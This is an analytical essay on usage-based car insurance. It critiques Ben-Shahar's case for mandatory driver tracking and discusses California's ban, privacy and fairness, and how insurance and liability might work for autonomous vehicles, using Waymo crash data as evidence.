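Taking the studies together, Ben-Shahar estimates that tracking drivers reduces fatal accidents by 30 percent. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so he calculates that tracking every car would save 12,000 lives a year. He concludes that the law should require tracking, as it requires seatbelts and airbags.

The calculation assumes that other drivers would respond as the volunteers did. Ben-Shahar thinks this is cautious, because volunteers are probably the safest drivers and have the least room to improve. Jin and Vasserman did find that safer drivers enrolled, but the insurer that Soleymanian and colleagues studied had rated its volunteers as riskier than average. Ben-Shahar also concedes in a footnote that volunteers may respond more strongly than most drivers.

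In Reimers and Shiller's theoretical model, good drivers can avoid accidents by making an effort, but for bad drivers the effort is too great to be worthwhile. This is a simplifying assumption, though they cite research linking recklessness to finding it harder to take care. If it is roughly right, compulsory tracking would change the driving of the most dangerous drivers least. Someone who drives drunk despite the risk to his own life may not stop for a discount, and premiums cannot influence someone who drives without insurance.

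The 12,000 figure also includes lives that tracking may already be saving. Ben-Shahar reports that 22 percent of policyholders had usage-based plans in 2022. If tracking was already making those drivers 30 percent safer, extending it to everyone else would save about 10,000 more lives.

There are some arguments for making tracking compulsory. Permanent tracking might sustain an effect that fades when a 30-day trial ends, and a compulsory scheme could charge bad drivers more as well as give good drivers discounts. Reimers and Shiller add that the market probably provides too little tracking because neither drivers nor their insurers bear the full cost of a crash, and they infer that policy should encourage it. Their conclusion is sounder than calling for a mandate, at least until someone randomly assigns tracking to ordinary policyholders and counts their crashes.

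### California's ban

California does not let insurers record where or how customers drive, even if the customers volunteer, though insurers may use a device to verify mileage. Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, requires auto premiums to reflect a driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of experience. State regulations let insurers consider fifteen other factors, including marital status and school performance, but insurers cannot offer a discount for gentle braking.

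The state's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, seemed open to change in 2019 and called the system "antiquated", but privacy advocates objected. In January 2022, after Elon Musk asked California to let Tesla price insurance on driving data, Lara replied that the state would not compromise on privacy and fair rates. The ban was still in force when Ben-Shahar wrote the book chapters, which cite events from 2024. A speaker on the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Tech Roundup Episode 14* estimated that a new ballot initiative to repeal the ban would cost tens of millions of dollars and expected a lawsuit if the legislature repealed it instead.

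Other states have milder restrictions. New York lets insurers use tracking data to lower premiums but not to raise them, and doesn't let them count phone use in the main score. Ben-Shahar finds it odd to call this consumer protection, since it shields people who text while driving.

Ben-Shahar argues more broadly that regulators count the harms a technology might do and ignore the burden of preventing them. He calls people who reason this way "precautionites". He is asking regulators to apply the Hand formula to their own precautions. The burden of California's ban includes the crashes that tracking would have prevented, which he estimates account for 1,200 of the state's roughly 4,000 road deaths a year.

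That figure assumes that every Californian would enrol, but lifting the ban would not make everyone do so. At 22 percent enrolment, the same calculation gives about 260 lives. Even a tenth of that would be a serious loss, and defenders of the ban would need to explain what harm to consenting drivers outweighs it. Ben-Shahar's argument against the ban is therefore much stronger than his argument for compulsory tracking.

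### Fairness, insurers' power and privacy

Critics worry that tracking will disadvantage poorer drivers, who more often work night shifts and may live in areas where scores are worse. Ben-Shahar replies that the older factors treat them worse. Drivers with poor credit pay 122 percent more than those with the best credit, about $1,566 a year. Poorer people also drive less, so they gain when mileage counts. He adds that weekday crashes peak between 4 and 8 p.m. rather than at night, but the number of crashes doesn't show the risk of each trip. In the same draft, he cites a National Safety Council figure that a quarter of driving and half of traffic deaths occur at night, so a careful insurer has reason to charge more for night driving.

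His comparison also assumes that tracking replaces the older factors, but Reimers and Shiller expected insurers to keep using public data such as gender alongside it. Poorer drivers can be sure of the full benefit only if regulators restrict credit scores and similar factors when they permit tracking.

Another complaint is that insurers own the data. A driver who switches company has to prove again that he drives safely, and in a dispute over a claim, an insurer might produce the recording only when it helps its own case. Ben-Shahar answers that competition passes the savings on to drivers. Reimers and Shiller's results partly support him. The first insurer to offer tracking in a state raised its profits by about 14 percent, but the gain shrank to under 1 percent once three or four rivals also offered it. Yet Progressive's safest tracked drivers still overpaid, even though they got the biggest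 discounts. In 2014 the company was paying out only 31 cents in claims for each dollar of their premiums, about half the industry average.

Ben-Shahar would let drivers take their records with them through a shared data bank. But Jin and Vasserman's simulations suggest that insurers have less reason to pay for tracking if they must share what they learn, and that consumers end up worse off.

Some consumer advocates also object that the scoring formulas are secret. Ben-Shahar replies that drivers can see their score, what lowered it and on which trip, which is more information than they got with credit-based premiums. If that is not enough, he would require better explanations instead of slowing adoption.

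On privacy, critics fear that insurers will sell location data or give it to the police, and that constant scoring takes away drivers' sense of control over their cars. Ben-Shahar is not troubled by examples in which tracking helped convict murderers and hit-and-run drivers. His main answer is that drivers consent to the tracking. Insurers track only drivers who have signed up, whereas most websites track people until they opt out.

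That answer does not cover data that insurers get in other ways. RealClearPolicy's *Driver Data* (2024) discusses a New York Times report that carmakers were sharing customers' driving behaviour with insurers, which then raised some people's rates sharply. Refusing consent can also become expensive. In Reimers and Shiller's model, once the good drivers have moved to tracked policies, the price of an ordinary policy rises to match the risk of the bad drivers who remain, so a careful driver who wants privacy pays the same as a reckless one.

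Compulsory tracking would not require drivers' consent, so Ben-Shahar cannot cite consent to defend his proposal. He would have to justify it by the number of lives saved, and limit what insurers may do with the data. For instance, a law could require the device to calculate the score inside the car and send the insurer only the result. Drivers would still get the feedback and the financial incentive, but the insurer would have no record of where they went.

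## How insurance changes when software drives

Ben-Shahar expects usage-based insurance to improve safety by changing how people drive. When an automated driving system is in control, nobody in the car can respond to a higher premium by braking more gently. The premium can still encourage the owner to maintain the car, for example by replacing worn tyres, cleaning the sensors and installing software updates. It could also reward people for wearing seatbelts, which they may stop doing once they feel safer, according to research cited in *Governing autonomous vehicles* (Taeihagh and Lim, 2018).

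The owner also decides how far the car travels. Ben-Shahar sees a good case for charging premiums by the mile, because every extra driver makes crashes more likely for everyone else. He cites an estimate that in the 1990s one more driver added between $1,725 and $3,239 to other drivers' accident and insurance costs. But he doubts the effect of per-mile premiums when they are billed as a lump sum. A driverless taxi company can instead include the cost of insurance in each fare.

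Most of the remaining risk depends on the company that writes the software and, in a taxi fleet, on whoever maintains the cars and decides where they run. Insurance improves their decisions only if they bear the cost of crashes.

### Three ways to pay for a crash

Anderson, Kalra and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Insurance and Liability in the Transformative Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, expected that liability might soon shift from drivers towards manufacturers. How much this shift affects manufacturers depends on how the insurance works. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a software fix costs $200 per car and prevents $300 of harm to other people over the car's life.

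In the simplest arrangement, the owner's insurer pays the victim and does not seek repayment from the manufacturer. The fix saves the insurer $300 in claims, and competition should lead insurers to pass that saving on to owners. The manufacturer gains only if buyers will pay more for a car that is cheaper to insure. They might pay up to $300 more if insurers set a separate premium for each model and software version. If insurers charge the same for every automated car, the safer one is no cheaper to insure, and the manufacturer leaves out the fix.

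Accurate premiums don't help much when the manufacturer discovers a fix for a fault after selling the car. It already has the buyer's money, so the owner gets the whole benefit of the lower premium. The manufacturer could charge for the update, but some owners would refuse to pay and leave the fault in place.

Alternatively, the owner's insurer can pay the victim and then recover the money from the manufacturer. Britain chose this approach in its Automated and Electric Vehicles Act. As passed in 2018, the Act makes an automated vehicle's insurer liable when the vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then claim against anyone else legally responsible, including the manufacturer. It can also limit what it pays an owner who skipped an update that they should have known was critical to safety. Germany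 had also passed a law on liability for autonomous vehicles by 2018, but most other governments that Taeihagh and Lim surveyed had only acknowledged the problem.

The manufacturer's incentive then depends on how often insurers recover their money. If they recover half of what they pay out, the fix saves the manufacturer $150, less than the $200 it costs. Insurers are still better placed than victims to bring these claims. An insurer with two hundred claims involving the same software can look for a pattern and afford to hire an engineer, while an injured cyclist knows about only one crash. In Ben-Shahar's recall model, a manufacturer profits from silence when victims do not connect their injuries to its product, so insurers that compare claims would make silence less profitable.

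Abraham and Rabin's plan would replace these individual recoveries with a fee. According to Covington's *Insurance for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), manufacturers would pay the fee to the federal government, which would reimburse personal auto insurers for the claims they pay. The fee would eventually depend on how often each manufacturer's cars crash. Until then, a manufacturer that made its cars safer would share most of the savings with its rivals.

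Finally, the manufacturer or fleet operator can insure itself by paying for crashes out of its own funds. It then keeps the full $300 that the fix saves, even if it installs the fix after the sale. The table compares the arrangements, assuming that buyers take future premiums into account and that the manufacturer finds any later fix soon after the sale.

| Who pays | Manufacturer's gain from the fix in a new car | Manufacturer's gain from the fix after the sale |
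|---|---|---|
| Owner's insurer, same premium for all automated cars | About $0 | $0 |
| Owner's insurer, separate premium for each model | $300 | $0 |
| Owner's insurer, which recovers half, same premium for all | About $150 | $150 |
| Owner's insurer, which recovers half, separate premium for each model | $300 | $150 |
| Manufacturer or fleet operator | $300 | $300 |

The manufacturer installs the fix only if it gains more than $200 by doing so, so self-insurance is the only one of these arrangements that reliably produces updates for cars already on the road. But a self-insured company may not have enough money to pay for the losses from a crash. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that 38 US states have rules on how much liability coverage an autonomous vehicle must carry. Arkansas requires at least $750,000, while California requires $5 million.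 The *Benavides* jury valued the losses from a single crash at about $129 million. A start-up that could never pay such a sum has too little reason to prevent the worst crashes.

Self-insurance also removes an outside check, because no liability insurer reviews the design. A policy with a large deductible would keep much of the benefit of both self-insurance and outside review. The company would pay for ordinary crashes itself, and an insurer with its own money at risk would examine the software before covering catastrophic ones.

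### What insurers charge in 2026

PYMNTS reports that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, will get both fleet insurance and product liability insurance from Allianz Partners for its launches in London and Munich. With one insurer behind both policies, a victim is less likely to wait while two companies argue over whether bad maintenance or bad software caused the crash. But if Allianz pays a claim under the fleet policy and recovers the money from Waymo as the maker of the software, it may only be moving money between its own policies. Waymo's incentive to prevent crashes would then come from its deductible and from how closely Allianz ties Waymo's next premium to its crash record.

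The insurer Lemonade charges drivers of privately owned Teslas about 50 percent less per mile when they use Full Self-Driving, Tesla's most advanced driving software. If a mile driven without the software costs 10 cents to insure, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year and uses the software for half of them pays $750 instead of $1,000.

This discount rewards drivers for switching the software on. Where a human must still supervise, the discount gives drivers no reason to watch the road, and it could encourage them to use the software where it performs badly, as George McGee did with Autopilot in Key Largo. An insurer could correct this by limiting the discount to suitable roads and withdrawing it from drivers whom the car's camera records looking away. The insurer should also check whether people use the software mainly on easy roads, because those miles would be cheap to insure whoever was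 driving.

More insurers will soon face these choices. Axios' *Insurers weigh who to blame when a self-driving car crashes* (2025) cites a forecast that more than half of new US cars will offer hands-free driving by 2028, and says insurers will need policies that separate the driver's liability from the vehicle's. It also notes that cars with advanced sensors usually cost more to repair. If crashes halve but the average repair costs 60 percent more, the total repair bill falls by only 20 percent.

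Much of the industry wants more evidence before it follows Lemonade. In July 2026 the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade group, called for "credible claims data" (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). It said that before insurers can price automated miles differently from human ones, they need to know how often automated cars crash, how severe the losses are, what causes them and what repairs cost.

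### Waymo's crash record

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, has partly answered how often automated cars crash. In the institute's *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and about 222 billion miles driven by people.

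It was hard to count crashes the same way for human drivers and autonomous vehicles. Until a change in 2025, companies had to report even minor incidents, such as scraping the underside of a car while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those that cause injury. The researchers therefore read the companies' reports of 736 crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 22 percent, including 89 crashes that involved Waymo cars. In 64 of those, the car had no human supervisor.

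Per mile, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer crashes that caused injury. The overall crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but the sample there was small. The 68 percent figure is based on 64 crashes, so chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from roughly 59 to 75 percent.

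The type of crash also matters to insurers. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 percent less often. Since adjusters usually blame the driver behind, Waymo's liability costs may have fallen by more than its crash rate.

The comparison could be wrong in either direction. It compares Waymo crashes that people *should* report with human crashes that they actually reported, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. But if the researchers excluded too many Waymo crashes, they made Waymo look too safe. For instance, they assumed that nobody would have called the police if a person complained of pain but then left the scene. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, careful driver would gain less than the average driver by switching to a Waymo.

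Fifty million miles is also too few to measure deaths, since Americans suffer only a little more than one road death per 100 million miles. This is a serious gap for insurers because the deadliest crashes can cost them the most. And a good record doesn't guarantee that the next version of the software will be safe. A faulty update can reach every car in a fleet on the same day, whereas a human driver's mistake usually causes one crash.

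Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that the results broadly agree with Waymo's own published research. This is reassuring because the institute judged the crashes itself, although it relied on Waymo for the mileage. It could not calculate crash rates for other companies. It counted 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, but neither company disclosed how far its cars had driven. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. Requiring mileage too would cost little and would let insurers charge more to cover a dangerous system than a safe one.

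### A shared bank of driving records

Ben-Shahar designed his shared bank of driving records to help human drivers change insurers. Today, Geico can keep a driver it has tracked without offering its best price, because the driver cannot take that record to Travelers.

The bank would work like a credit bureau. It would hold each customer's driving history with all the detail held by the insurer that collected it, and any insurer the customer authorised could see it. In an earlier draft, Ben-Shahar also considered a simpler right to take driving data to a new insurer, like the right to keep a phone number when changing networks. He thinks the law would probably have to require a bank, and he expects privacy advocates to oppose it as surveillance.

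Italian lawmakers have approved a version of the simpler right. According to *Risks and benefits of data portability*, a provision in Italy's annual competition law encourages drivers to transfer data such as distance, types of road and travel times from the black boxes that their car insurance requires. These transfers work only if each company can read the others' data, so any bank would need a common format too.

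Whether the bank would help insurers price automated systems has to be inferred from Ben-Shahar's proposal. An owner's past driving is no guide to how well software drives, so insurers would need records grouped by software version, showing the miles driven, the types of road, the crashes and whether the system was engaged.

Pooling would be especially useful to small insurers. An insurer covering 1,000 automated cars, each driven 10,000 miles a year, would see about 13 reportable crashes annually at Waymo's rate. If a competing system had 20 crashes over the same distance, the difference could easily be due to luck. If ten such insurers pooled their records, they would be comparing about 130 crashes with 200, a difference unlikely to be due to luck. Pooling would also help insurers compete with Tesla's insurance arm, which already has the data from Tesla's cars.

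Two objections to the original bank are weaker when software drives. Jin and Vasserman found that sharing might discourage insurers from paying for tracking, but automated driving systems record much of this data anyway. Manufacturers might respond to sharing by recording less, so the law should set a minimum. The privacy objection is also weaker, because insurers could compare software versions without knowing who was in the car. The bank would be a good way to learn about ordinary crashes, but it would still take a long time to reveal differences in death rates, and each major software update would make older records less useful.

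### Charging by neighbourhood

In *Discrimination Issues in Usage-based Insurance for Traditional and Autonomous Vehicles*, Brandao argues that usage-based pricing can discriminate indirectly, restrict people's freedom and reinforce inequality. He sees an incentive to insure autonomous vehicles the same way and expects this to create new forms of discrimination.

In one of Brandao's scenarios, insurers charge more for driving on the poorly maintained roads of low-income areas. Drivers then avoid those areas, so local businesses suffer, house prices fall and more poor residents move in. Ben-Shahar answers that this scenario depends on too many unproven assumptions. Insurers do not currently charge more for such streets, and drivers might not notice if they did. He adds in the book that rich and poor people mostly drive on the same roads.

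That answer is persuasive for human drivers, but automation weakens part of it. A person may ignore a few extra cents, but a taxi company's software could compare the insurance cost of every street. The company could then raise fares in the expensive areas or stop serving them. One company's decision could therefore have the effect that Ben-Shahar doubts thousands of separate drivers would produce. This depends on insurers charging by street, and neither writer shows that they do.

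Automation also undermines Ben-Shahar's main defence of usage-based pricing, that people pay for how they drive rather than who they are. A passenger in a driverless car does not drive, so a price based on her trips mostly reflects where and when she travels. By his own reasoning, insurers should charge owners for mileage and poor maintenance, and charge the company for the rest.

Brandao considers several alternatives, including no-fault compensation, fairer and more explainable algorithms, and national funds. A national fund could spread the cost of risky neighbourhoods across everyone. But if all companies paid the same rate, a company that made the $200 fix would save almost nothing. A better fund would base each company's contribution on its crashes per mile, adjusted for the difficulty of the roads so that companies could not save money by avoiding poor areas. The fund would not need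 to track individual passengers, but every company would have to disclose its mileage, as Waymo already does.
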